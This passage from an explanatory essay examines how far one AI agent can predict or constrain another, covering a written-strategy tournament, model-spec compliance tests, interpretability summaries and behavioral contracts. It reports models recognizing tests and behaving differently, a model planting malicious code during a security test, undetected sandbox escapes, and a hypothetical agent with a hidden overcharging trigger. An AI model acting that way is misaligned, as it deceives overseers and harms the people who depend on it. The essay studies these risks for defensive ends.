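| **Mirror, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability** | Selfish |
| **Conditional cooperator and Intelligence** | Selfish and Generous |
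| **Chivalry** | Selfish, Intelligence, Conditional cooperator and the coalition |
| **Cooperation coalition** | everybody except Mirror, Conditional cooperator and its own copy |
| **Selfish** | everybody, including its own copy |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Receiving one share was worth about as much as not giving five, as a comparison of the top two shows. The coalition gave five fewer shares than Mirror, which raised its score by 3.38, but it received one fewer, which lowered its score by 3.43.

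The missing share was Chivalry's. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous shares with Selfish, which sustains defectors. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Both reward cooperation and punish defection, yet they take from each other because they disagree about how to treat a third party. Two agents can therefore correctly recognize each other as conditional cooperators and still fail to cooperate.

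Glass had two other models judge the same 81 combinations. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All five disputed cases depended on fine distinctions, such as whether the coalition should count Anti-exploiter as overly generous. This shows that the readings don't depend much on the choice of model, but the models could share a mistake, and there is no independent answer key. In eight rounds involving Chivalry's document, Claude Fable 5's safety filters wrongly flagged harmless text as a cybersecurity risk and blocked the request, so an older Claude model was used instead. Someone whose counterpart runs such a filter could lose a deal because the filter blocked a document before the counterpart could judge it.

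### Reacting to behavior or to wording

CliqueBot reacts to how a program is written, while FairBot reacts to what the program does. Glass makes the same distinction between written strategies. He calls a strategy extensional if it treats behaviorally equivalent recipients alike, and intensional if it reacts to features that don't affect behavior, such as a label, a writing style or an agreed keyword. The tournament's rules forbid secret handshakes based on such features.

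His formal definition makes every strategy in the pool extensional automatically, because it counts two strategies as equivalent only if every strategy in the pool also treats them alike. The distinction between extensional and non-extensional strategies becomes meaningful if equivalence requires only that two strategies make the same decisions.

By that standard, Mirror, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability are equivalent in this pool, since each shares with everyone except Selfish. But the coalition shares with Mirror and takes from the other two, because its document limits sharing to recipients whose own sharing depends on the coalition's. Mirror would stop sharing with the coalition if the coalition took from it, whereas Anti-exploiter checks only whether a recipient seems cooperative, and keeps sharing even while the coalition takes from it. This difference is in the documents but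 would not show up in a list of the nine decisions each strategy made. By reading the documents, an agent can therefore learn about situations that never came up in a test.

Glass calls a strategy legible if others classify it in line with its behavior. In this game, being legible matters more than reading others well, because a strategy loses 0.68 when it wrongly shares as dictator but 3.43 each time others wrongly take it for a defector. The family's agent therefore has good reason to state its conditions plainly.

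More information about an agent doesn't always make it easier to understand. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments in which six language models faced several social dilemmas under different rules. Scores ran from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation) and averaged 0.072 without any supporting rules. Showing each model its partner's recent record raised the average to 0.321, but adding the records of the partner's former partners, and of those partners' partners, lowered it to 0.227. With binding contracts, which spell out what each action will cost, the average was 0.801. Tewolde suggests that the models found contracts easier to understand than histories, but the experiments tried only one or two versions of each mechanism.

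### A rule with two consistent answers

Mirror's rule is "share if and only if the recipient would share with me". When two Mirrors meet, each decision depends on the other. Writing $x$ and $y$ for the decisions of the two players, the rule requires

$$x = y \quad\text{and}\quad y = x.$$

Both sharing satisfies these equations, and so does both taking. Working through "I share if you share if I share..." never settles which.

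Earlier programs had built-in ways out of this circle. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, and the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates without simulating anyone. Mirror's document contains nothing similar, so the judging model has to choose an answer. When Mirror met Universalizability, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to decide whether copies of Mirror would share with each other. It saw "no inherent bias toward TAKE" in Mirror's rule, compared the rule to tit for tat, and concluded that the copies would share.

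Glass defends this as what the document's writer probably intended, and all three judges resolved it the same way. But intention is an uncertain guide to such rules, since two CupodBots also look friendly but defect against each other.

The tournament also used a single judge for both sides. If the family and the agency both adopted Mirror's rule but relied on different models, one might settle on sharing and the other on taking. The family could then end up with 3.43 and the agency with 7.55, even though both followed the rule. An author can avoid this problem by basing the rule on a question that has a definite answer. Chivalry's rule depends on how the recipient would treat Generous, a player who always shares. When two Chivalry players meet, each has to work out only how the other would treat Generous, which leads to sharing after a few steps.

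### Misreading and manipulation

A language model's main advantage over CliqueBot's comparison is that it tolerates differences in wording. Renaming nearly everything in a program lowered o4-mini's score on SPARC by only about four points, while renaming a single variable makes CliqueBot defect. The family and the agency can each write their own strategy without supplying a proof, but they have to accept that the model reading the strategies makes mistakes.

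Models can consistently misread rules that have exceptions to their exceptions. An agent might have the rule "never spend more than 2,000 euros, unless the family approves, unless the approval came by email". Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules of this form. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, the model that judged Glass's tournament, got 61 of 68 questions right about an invented law on spacecraft certification. The researchers then asked each of the seven failed questions ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong, so a majority vote among repeated readings would not have helped. Adding a warning about exceptions to the instructions corrected some errors but caused 20 new ones in the opposite direction.

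By April, the model offered under the same name answered all but about 1.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 improved from 96.6% to 100% on a set of insurance questions, with the same prompt and no announced change of version. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells a competing product that turns rules into formal logic, so they have an interest in showing that models are unreliable. The unannounced changes they report matter even when they are improvements, because a change in the judge can change what an agreement means although nobody has edited either document. To prevent this, the two parties have to agree on the exact model that will read the documents and have a way to check that it is the one running.

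A counterpart can also write text to influence the reader. When Glass first invited entries in November 2025, a commenter predicted that the contest would turn into adversarial prompt-writing, with entrants submitting text that makes the judge favor them whatever the other document contains. The reply was that a person reviews the strategies and rejects clear attempts to do this. The judge is also instructed to follow only the dictator's strategy, and it sees the recipient's document as numbered, quoted lines. The results therefore hold for entries that a person has screened, and two agents meeting on the internet would have no such reviewer.

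Text can mislead a model without containing instructions. In an example from *CodeCrash* (2025), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, traced a short function step by step and reached the correct result. It then accepted a false comment that the function's updates had no effect, contradicting its own reasoning. Removing comments from code, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did, prevents this particular trick. In a plain-language strategy, however, the text that determines behavior isn't separated from the text that comments on it.

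Summaries can also be abused. Tewolde reports that models cooperate more when told that their counterpart is similar to them, and that it made little difference whether the similarity score was based on a meaningful comparison or arbitrary. Anyone who can supply the score could therefore obtain cooperation without having earned it.

### When the document is the behavior

In Glass's game, a document can't misrepresent a strategy's decisions, because the judge makes those decisions by applying the document. If someone replaced Selfish's text with Mirror's to make it look trustworthy, the judge would apply the new text and the strategy would start sharing.

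Nothing ties a real agent to its description in this way. The travel agency could publish Mirror's rule but run an agent with instructions to favor hotels that pay a commission. Even if the agency is sincere, its model might not follow the published rule reliably. A perfect reader of the rule would learn only what the agency had promised. Glass accepts that, outside the game, people can't find out by asking whether an agent follows its description. They have to test its behavior, run simulations or examine its internal workings, and the agent may be trying to look good during those investigations.

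## Predicting a model from tests and from summaries of its internals

Even if the travel agency never describes how its agent behaves, the developer of the underlying model may have done so. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both are behavior specifications in ordinary language. Unlike a strategy in Glass's tournament, a model can depart from its specification, because the developer has to train the model to follow it and the training can fall short.

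The Model Spec may also guarantee the family little. In one of OpenAI's test cases, a business tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The correct answer is one haiku, because the business's instructions outrank the user's. By the same logic, an agent that follows the Model Spec perfectly will generally put the agency's instructions above the family's wishes. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, leaves open whether companies that build on a model should publish their own specifications, with evidence that their systems follow them.

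### How closely models follow their specifications

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum standard that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own document when judged by the developer's own model. The researchers took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from a 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. When each developer's model judged itself, Anthropic's followed its document in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%.

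The researchers picked prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI later published of its own, with 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer complies if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight clauses by importance or by how often they matter in practice. The prompts are also everyday text conversations without tricks, unlike the work of a booking agent, which uses tools and may receive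 malicious emails.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) tested models against rules from eleven documents, including the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. It used four prompts per rule, ranging from a direct request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. When two other models rejudged the same answers, the ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A family could rely on such a test to choose between two agents, but not to check that an agent scores above 0.8.

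Their main score excludes requests that a model refuses, so a model can improve its score by refusing selectively. Similarly, an agent can stay within the family's spending limit by never booking anything.

Rhodes and Singer also found developers' documents easier to test than regulations. They kept a rule only if an AI assistant could follow or break it in a single response or tool call. This left 68% of the rules in the two developers' specifications but only 25% of those in financial conduct regulations, because regulations mostly bind firms. For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI.

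### Where the documents are ambiguous

Some failures are the fault of the specification itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such cases on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

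Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests, and the researchers measured how much their answers differed. Three of the twelve (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then judged the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. o3 was one of the five, so it also judged its own answers. An answer failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers a sample of 1,000 requests.

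| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drawn from the whole set** | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| **All twelve models disagree strongly** | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| **The five OpenAI models disagree strongly** | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all of them fail, there may be no answer that passes. For example, Zhang and colleagues found requests for risky information that had a plausible research use. Helping would violate a safety principle, but refusing would violate the instruction to "assume best intentions".

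The judges often disagreed too. Of the same 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Agreement among the three judges was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a model used a simplified example to explain how banks assess loans. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer because the model had made clear that it didn't know any bank's real method, but o3 objected to the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice.

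A judge can also read a clause too literally. The Model Spec tells models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic safety advice with a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues report that judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the explanation could have saved a life. The family and the agency could agree on a document's wording and still disagree about whether the agent had broken it.

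### What a clean record supports

None of these models comes close to a perfect score on its whole specification, but an agent might achieve one on a narrower promise. Suppose a laboratory draws 3,000 requests at random from the agency's past business, and the agent stays within the budget every time. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 3{,}000$ that is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher failure rate. The laboratory can therefore state with 95% confidence that the agent fails on less than about 0.1% of such requests. In general, the upper limit after $n$ clean tests is

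$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The limit applies to whatever the laboratory counts as one test. If each test was a single payment and a long trip takes 200 payments, a failure rate of 0.1% per payment gives a

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

chance of at least one failure during the trip. Bringing that down to 1% would take a failure rate of about 0.005% per payment, and therefore about 60,000 clean tests.

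The tests also have to be independent. A laboratory might write 30 requests and have a language model reword each of them 100 times. If the agent treats all rewordings of a request alike, the laboratory has effectively run only 30 tests, and the limit is almost 10%.

Real customers may also make different requests than the laboratory did. If no kind of request is more than $w$ times as common in real use as in the tests, the failure rate in real use is at most $w$ times the rate in the tests. With $w = 5$, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If customers make a kind of request that never came up in the tests, no $w$ is large enough, and the test record sets no limit on the failure rate.

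A dishonest agency can exploit this. Suppose its agent stays within the budget unless the booking reference ends in 7391. If the laboratory uses random references, about one test in 10,000 will have that ending, so the agent has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The laboratory's limit is correct for random references, since the agent fails on only 0.01% of them. But the agency assigns the references, and it can give one ending in 7391 to any family it wants to overcharge.

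### Models that suspect a test

An agent that can recognize a test may not need a planted trigger to behave differently outside it. Duclaux and colleagues pointed out that if an agent can always recognize a test, its test results give the other side no reason to cooperate.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, now regularly sees signs that models recognize when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, states that in 96% of runs in one pre-release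 test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Suppose the agency's agent suspected a test in 96% of the laboratory's 3,000 trials and always behaved well when it did. Only the other 120 trials would then show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and if all 120 were clean, the limit would be about 2.5% instead of 0.1%. This reading of the 96% is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then dismiss the idea, or behave the same either way. Anthropic's constitution calls for consistent behavior whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

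Models differ in how much their behavior changes when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

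OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially if the information was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, a model might push past a warning because it thinks the test measures persistence.

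A test may make an agent look better or worse than it is, depending on the model and on what the model takes the test to be about, so the family can't just mark down every result by a fixed amount. Choosing an agent built on a different developer's model may not help either. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no awareness of tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

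Testers have often looked for signs of suspicion in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for the earlier models in the test was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

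A laboratory that grades only an agent's actions can also miss failures. In another of the institute's experiments, models tried to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Tests set no upper limit on the rate of a kind of failure that the grader always misses, whereas missing half of all failures at random only doubles the limit.

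OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and with audits that deliberately look for bad behavior, because each method has gaps. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for signs of deception, warns that a model's awareness of being tested could undermine the evidence a test provides. Some of that awareness may be visible only inside the model. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that internal readings showed Claude Mythos recognizing tests and changing its behavior with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

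### Turning activations into words

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations contain information about what the model is doing, but nobody can read them directly. An interpretability summary translates some of that information into words.

The simplest method is a probe. Researchers collect a model's activations in cases where they know the answer, for example while it reads true and false statements, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. They can then apply the classifier to new activations, but it detects only the distinction they chose in advance.

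A sparse autoencoder doesn't need the question in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the $f_i$ are zero. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages in which it is most active and describes what they have in common. A feature that responds to passages about sales commissions might get the label "commission". The label is a guess from examples, and the feature may also respond to something that those examples didn't include.

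Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain English. An activation oracle takes activations and an ordinary question as input. Someone could give it activations from the agency's agent while the agent compares hotels, and ask what the agent is trying to achieve. Oracles trained on a variety of tasks also worked in settings unlike their training. On auditing benchmarks, which measure how well a method uncovers facts about a model, they matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods. Because an oracle is itself a language model, its wrong answers can sound as convincing as its right ones.

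Anthropic already uses readings of a model's internals in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools went through the transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioral audit and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect this awareness to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Someone who knows only the 43% figure can't predict how the model will behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

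### Testing a summary by prediction

A summary is useful to the family if it helps somebody predict what the agency's agent will do with a new request. Researchers call this simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a test with two phases. Let $x$ be a request, $y$ the model's answer, $x'$ a changed version of the request, and $e$ an explanation of the answer. A predictor $P$ guesses the model's answer to $x'$ once without the explanation and once with it:

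$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x').$$

The value of a summary of a model's internals is how much it improves predictions of the model's behavior. Suppose a predictor is correct on 800 of 1,000 new requests without the summary and 830 with it. If the summary corrected 50 wrong predictions and spoiled 20 right ones, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times if corrections and spoiled predictions were equally likely.

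The first phase is essential because a good predictor may not need the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran both phases with people and with language models as predictors. Language models are cheaper than people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation. A predictor can work out the answer to the new question itself and predict that the other model will give the same answer. It would then score well even if the explanation were nonsense.

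The choice of requests matters just as much. If the agent stays within the budget 999 times in 1,000, a predictor that always guesses "stays within the budget" is right 99.9% of the time, and even a perfect summary could improve on that by only 0.1 percentage points. A fair test would include many requests on which the agent could plausibly either stay within the budget or exceed it.

Explanations that models write about their own behavior have done poorly on this kind of test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models on five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and found that the explanations didn't help. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the explanations often contained confident, specific and wrong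 claims about what would change the model's answer. The researchers cite a more positive result by Mayne and colleagues (2026) and suggest that the studies' different tasks may explain the difference.

Predictions based on a model's own answers can also be wrong. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results for models from other providers.

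These results concern what models write about themselves. An oracle reads a model's activations instead, so it could pick up something that the model's own account leaves out. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles succeeded at auditing, but that doesn't settle whether they would help with prediction. If an auditor learns that the agency's agent has a hidden preference for certain hotels, that is important, but the family still needs to know whether the agent will act on it in this booking.

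A summary doesn't have to be perfect to support cooperation. Suppose a summary flags 80% of the agents that would defect and 5% of those that would cooperate, and the family's agent cooperates with any agent that isn't flagged. It then cooperates with 95% of cooperators and 20% of defectors. The difference of 0.75 is well above the 1/3 needed to make cooperating worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, so an agency that expected such a check would earn more by running an honest agent. This holds only if the agency can't change the summary without changing how the agent behaves.

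### From one agent to another

The studies above gave explanations or readings to researchers, auditors and predictors that had nothing to gain from the outcome. None of them tested whether an agent can rely on a summary of a counterpart whose principal has different goals. That would require someone to write a summary that both sides accept.

The agency knows its own instructions, but it has a reason to make its agent look good. It might pick the most flattering of several summaries, or train the agent until the readings look harmless while its behavior stays the same. The model's developer has the weights, but it may not know which instructions and tools the agency added. An independent auditor would need both the weights and the agency's instructions, which the developer and the agency prefer to keep secret. The family can't produce the summary itself, because it has no access to the activations.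 Even if the agency sent it some, the family couldn't tell whether they came from this agent or from a better-behaved one.

An accurate summary of the model alone might still miss an instruction from the agency to favor hotels that pay a commission. So the auditor would have to examine the model with the agency's instructions and tools in place, on requests like the family's. The auditor could then sign the summary together with cryptographic hashes of the weights, the instructions and the list of tools, and attestation could confirm that the machine handling the booking uses the same versions.

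When the agency changes any of these files, the hashes no longer match, so the family knows that the summary describes an older agent, but not whether the change matters. In peralice's experiment, someone who had learned from Fable 5.1 that mentioning a benchmark makes little difference would have been wrong about the next version. An update can also make a model violate its published specification. Ahmed and colleagues recall that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec.

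After each update, the auditor could give predictors the old summary and a set of new requests, and check whether the summary still improves their predictions of the new version's behavior. If it does, the auditor can sign the summary again; otherwise, the auditor has to write a new one. The requests would have to stay secret until the test, because an agency that knew them could train its agent to match the old summary on exactly those requests.

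An experiment between agents could use the same payoffs as the program games. One agent would read a summary of the other and then choose whether to cooperate. The researchers would measure how much more often it cooperates with cooperators than with defectors, and check whether the difference exceeds 1/3. They would then let the other side train its agent against the summary-writing tool, update the model, and measure again.

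## Behavioral contracts for language-model agents

The family does not need to fully predict what the agency's agent will do if something stops the agent whenever it exceeds a limit. A bank that refuses payments above 2,000 euros enforces one such limit. A behavioral contract covers many at once. It is a machine-checkable specification of an agent's permitted actions, its expected results, and the conditions under which the contract applies. A separate program, the monitor, checks the agent's behavior against the contract while the agent works.

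### Contracts between pieces of software

The idea comes from ordinary programming. In 1992 Bertrand Meyer described "design by contract", in which programmers attach three kinds of conditions to a component. For a function that pays refunds, they might be:

- **Precondition**, which must hold before the function starts: the booking exists and the customer has paid for it.
- **Postcondition**, which must hold when it finishes: the customer's balance has risen by the amount of the refund.
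- **Invariant**, which must hold before and after every call: total refunds on a booking never exceed what the customer paid.

The conditions also show where the fault lies. The caller is at fault if the precondition was false, and the function is at fault if the precondition was true but the postcondition is false.

Engineers who build physical systems use a related form, the assume-guarantee contract, in which a component promises something only if its surroundings meet stated conditions. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give a refund example. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent pays refunds only within the authorized limit. If $M$ is the set of things the agent might do, $A$ the set of cases in which the assumption holds and $G$ the set in which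 the guarantee holds, the agent meets the contract when

$$M \subseteq G \cup \overline{A},$$

where $\overline{A}$ is every case in which the assumption fails.

An agent therefore can't break the contract when the assumption is false, whatever it does. The family should read the assumptions as closely as the promises. If the agency added an assumption that no incoming email contains misleading instructions, the guarantee wouldn't cover the situation the family is worried about.

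### What a monitor can stop

"The agent never pays a refund above 500 euros" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation has a first offending action, which a monitor can block if it detects the action before it is executed. Fred Schneider analyzed this kind of enforcement in 2000.

"The customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, meaning that something good happens at some point. As long as the session continues, the agent might still answer, so no single action breaks the rule. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the answer never comes. A monitor can't record a failure until the session ends.

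Adding a deadline, such as "within three steps", lets the monitor raise an alarm if the agent hasn't answered by then. Blocking actions still can't produce the missing answer, so the monitor needs another remedy, such as reminding the agent or calling a person.

A monitor is also limited to what it can observe. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a testing tool that judges a black-box agent, one with only its inputs and outputs visible, by what the agent says. From the outside, the family can check that the agency's agent wrote "I have refunded you", but not that it called the payment system.

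### A refund agent under contract

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapted Meyer's scheme to language-model agents. Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, a senior manager at the consulting firm Accenture, wrote the paper alone and had a patent pending on the method.

The framework separates invariants, which are conditions on the agent's state, from governance rules, which are conditions on its actions. Either can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard condition breaches the contract. An agent may violate a soft condition if it soon recovers, because a language model's output varies at random and almost no agent would get the tone of every reply right.

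Bhardwaj's test collection includes a customer-support contract with refund caps. A simplified contract of this kind for the agency's refund agent might contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Precondition** | The customer has logged in and the booking exists |
| **Hard invariant** | No reply contains another customer's data |
| **Hard governance rules** | No refund exceeds 500 euros; no refund exceeds what the customer paid |
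| **Soft rules** | Replies are polite, cite the refund policy, give a payment date, stay under 200 words and answer the question |
| **Recovery** | Tell the model which soft rules it broke and have it reply again |

Let $C_{\text{hard}}(t)$ and $C_{\text{soft}}(t)$ be the shares of hard and soft rules that hold at step $t$. An agent satisfies the contract with probability $p$, tolerance $\delta$ and recovery window $k$ if, given that the preconditions hold at the start, both of these are true:

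1. With probability at least $p$, $C_{\text{hard}}(t) = 1$ at every step of the session.
2. With probability at least $p$, whenever $C_{\text{soft}}(t)$ falls below $1-\delta$, it is back to at least $1-\delta$ within $k$ steps.

Suppose $p = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $k = 3$. At step 4 an angry customer gets a curt reply with no payment date. Three of the five soft rules hold, so $C_{\text{soft}}$ is 0.6, below the required 0.8. The monitor prompts the model again, and at step 5 the reply is polite but still has no date, which raises the score to 0.8, within the tolerance. If the score had stayed at 0.6 through step 7, the agent would have failed to recover within the three steps allowed, and the monitor might have passed the customer to a person.

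At step 6 the customer forwards an email, supposedly from the agency's manager, approving 900 euros. The agent then tries to pay. The payment would break a hard rule, so the recovery window doesn't apply. A monitor in front of the payment system blocks the call, whereas one that only keeps a log records the breach after the money has been sent.

The contract sets $p$, but someone still has to test whether the agent meets it. By the 3/$n$ rule for clean test records, supporting $p = 0.99$ takes about 300 sessions without a breach.

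Recovery matters most in long sessions. If an agent follows its soft rules at each step with probability 0.99, independently, it gets through 100 steps without a slip only 37% of the time. If recovery repairs 95% of slips, the chance that some slip goes unrepaired is at most $100 \times 0.01 \times 0.05$, or 5%. Recovery doesn't help with hard rules, because a better second reply doesn't reverse a payment.

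### The drift score

Bhardwaj also wanted a warning before an agent breaks its rules. The drift score combines the share of rules currently broken with a measure of how unusual the agent's recent actions are:

$$D(t) = w_c\,\big(1 - C(t)\big) + w_d\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_{\text{obs}}(t)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$C(t)$ is the weighted share of all rules that hold. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the mix of recent actions with the mix in an earlier, well-behaved calibration period. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), gives the default weights as 0.6 and 0.4 and reports that the patent claim has been withdrawn.

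At step 4 above, two of the eight hard and soft rules fail, so with equal weights the first part of the drift score is 0.25. If refunds make up 40% of the agent's recent actions, compared with 10% during calibration, the divergence is about 0.09. The drift score is then $0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.09$, or about 0.19. An airline strike could also raise the score without any fault in the agent, because more customers would be entitled to refunds. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the calibration can become outdated and that the software cannot redo it automatically.

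Bhardwaj models drift as a random process that rises at a natural rate $\alpha$ while enforcement pulls it back at a rate $\gamma$, so that it averages $\alpha/\gamma$ in the long run. The theorem's main condition, $\gamma > \alpha$, keeps this average below 1. But the drift score can't exceed 1 anyway, so the condition guarantees very little unless $\gamma$ is much larger than $\alpha$. The data don't clearly show drift leveling off, either. In sessions of twelve turns, GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the last one. Bhardwaj counts this as bounded drift, but the score was still rising when the sessions ended, so we can't tell where it would level off.

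### What the first experiments measured

In the main experiment, seven models acted as financial advisers in 420 sessions of six turns each. Half the sessions used a contract with 12 rules. In those sessions, the models' instructions included the rules, and a model got a second try after breaking a soft rule. GPT-4o-mini judged every turn.

The agents kept 97.3% of the hard rules with the contract and 96.1% without it. Mistral Large 3 improved from 83.8% to 88.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 91.4% to 94.6%, while the other five models showed no significant change. The monitor logged hard violations without blocking them, so these figures mostly reflect the effect of telling a model the rules and don't measure how well blocking works.

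The results for soft rules look worse. Agents under contract broke 6.15 soft rules per session, while those without one broke 0.10. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", meaning that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unseen. But Bhardwaj also reports that the same evaluator later checked recordings of the sessions without a contract and found almost no violations. The sequel explains the gap differently, saying that an unmonitored agent detects about zero violations by construction. Under either explanation, the experiment gives no evidence that contracts make agents follow soft rules better.

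The evidence for recovery has a similar problem. Switching recovery off lowered an overall reliability index by about 0.21, and Bhardwaj concludes that recovery contributes more than any other component. But for each of the four models in that test, the number of soft violations was the same with and without recovery. The index includes a term for successful recovery, so it falls when recovery is off even if the quality of the agent's replies doesn't change.

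Microsoft's content filter reacted to words such as "prohibited" in the contract and blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions until Bhardwaj softened the wording and chose a less strict filter. The monitor is also limited to comparing values it receives. It can read a refund's amount from the payment request, but a rule that politeness must score at least 0.7 requires another model to produce the score, and that model becomes part of the trusted base.

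### Two copies that fail together

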